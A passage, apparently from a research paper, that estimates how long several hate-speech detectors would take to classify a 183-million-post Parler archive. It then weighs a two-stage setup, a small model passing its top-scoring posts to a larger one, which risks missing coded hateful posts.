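The remedies also produce detectors that run at different speeds. Using speeds measured by Zhang and colleagues and by Girón and colleagues, the table estimates how long one copy of each detector would take to classify the 183 million items in Israeli and Tsur's Parler archive.

| Detector | Speed | Time for the Parler archive |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 520 posts a second | 4 days |
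| Qwen3, 32 billion parameters, prompted | about 47 a second | 6 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6, prompted | about 5 a second | 13 months |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters, with the ten-question checklist | one post in 2.7 seconds | 16 years |

The checklist time comes from a slower graphics card than the others, and running many copies in parallel can shorten all these times at extra cost. Even so, the differences are large enough to determine which method a small research group can use.

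A group could combine them by running a small fine-tuned model on every post and sending only the highest-scoring tenth to a larger one. Qwen3 would then need four or five days instead of six weeks. But hateful posts that the small model scores too low would never reach the larger one, and if the small model doesn't know the site's vocabulary, those will tend to be the coded posts. The group would still need some local labels, or at least a list of the site's current terms, for the first stage.
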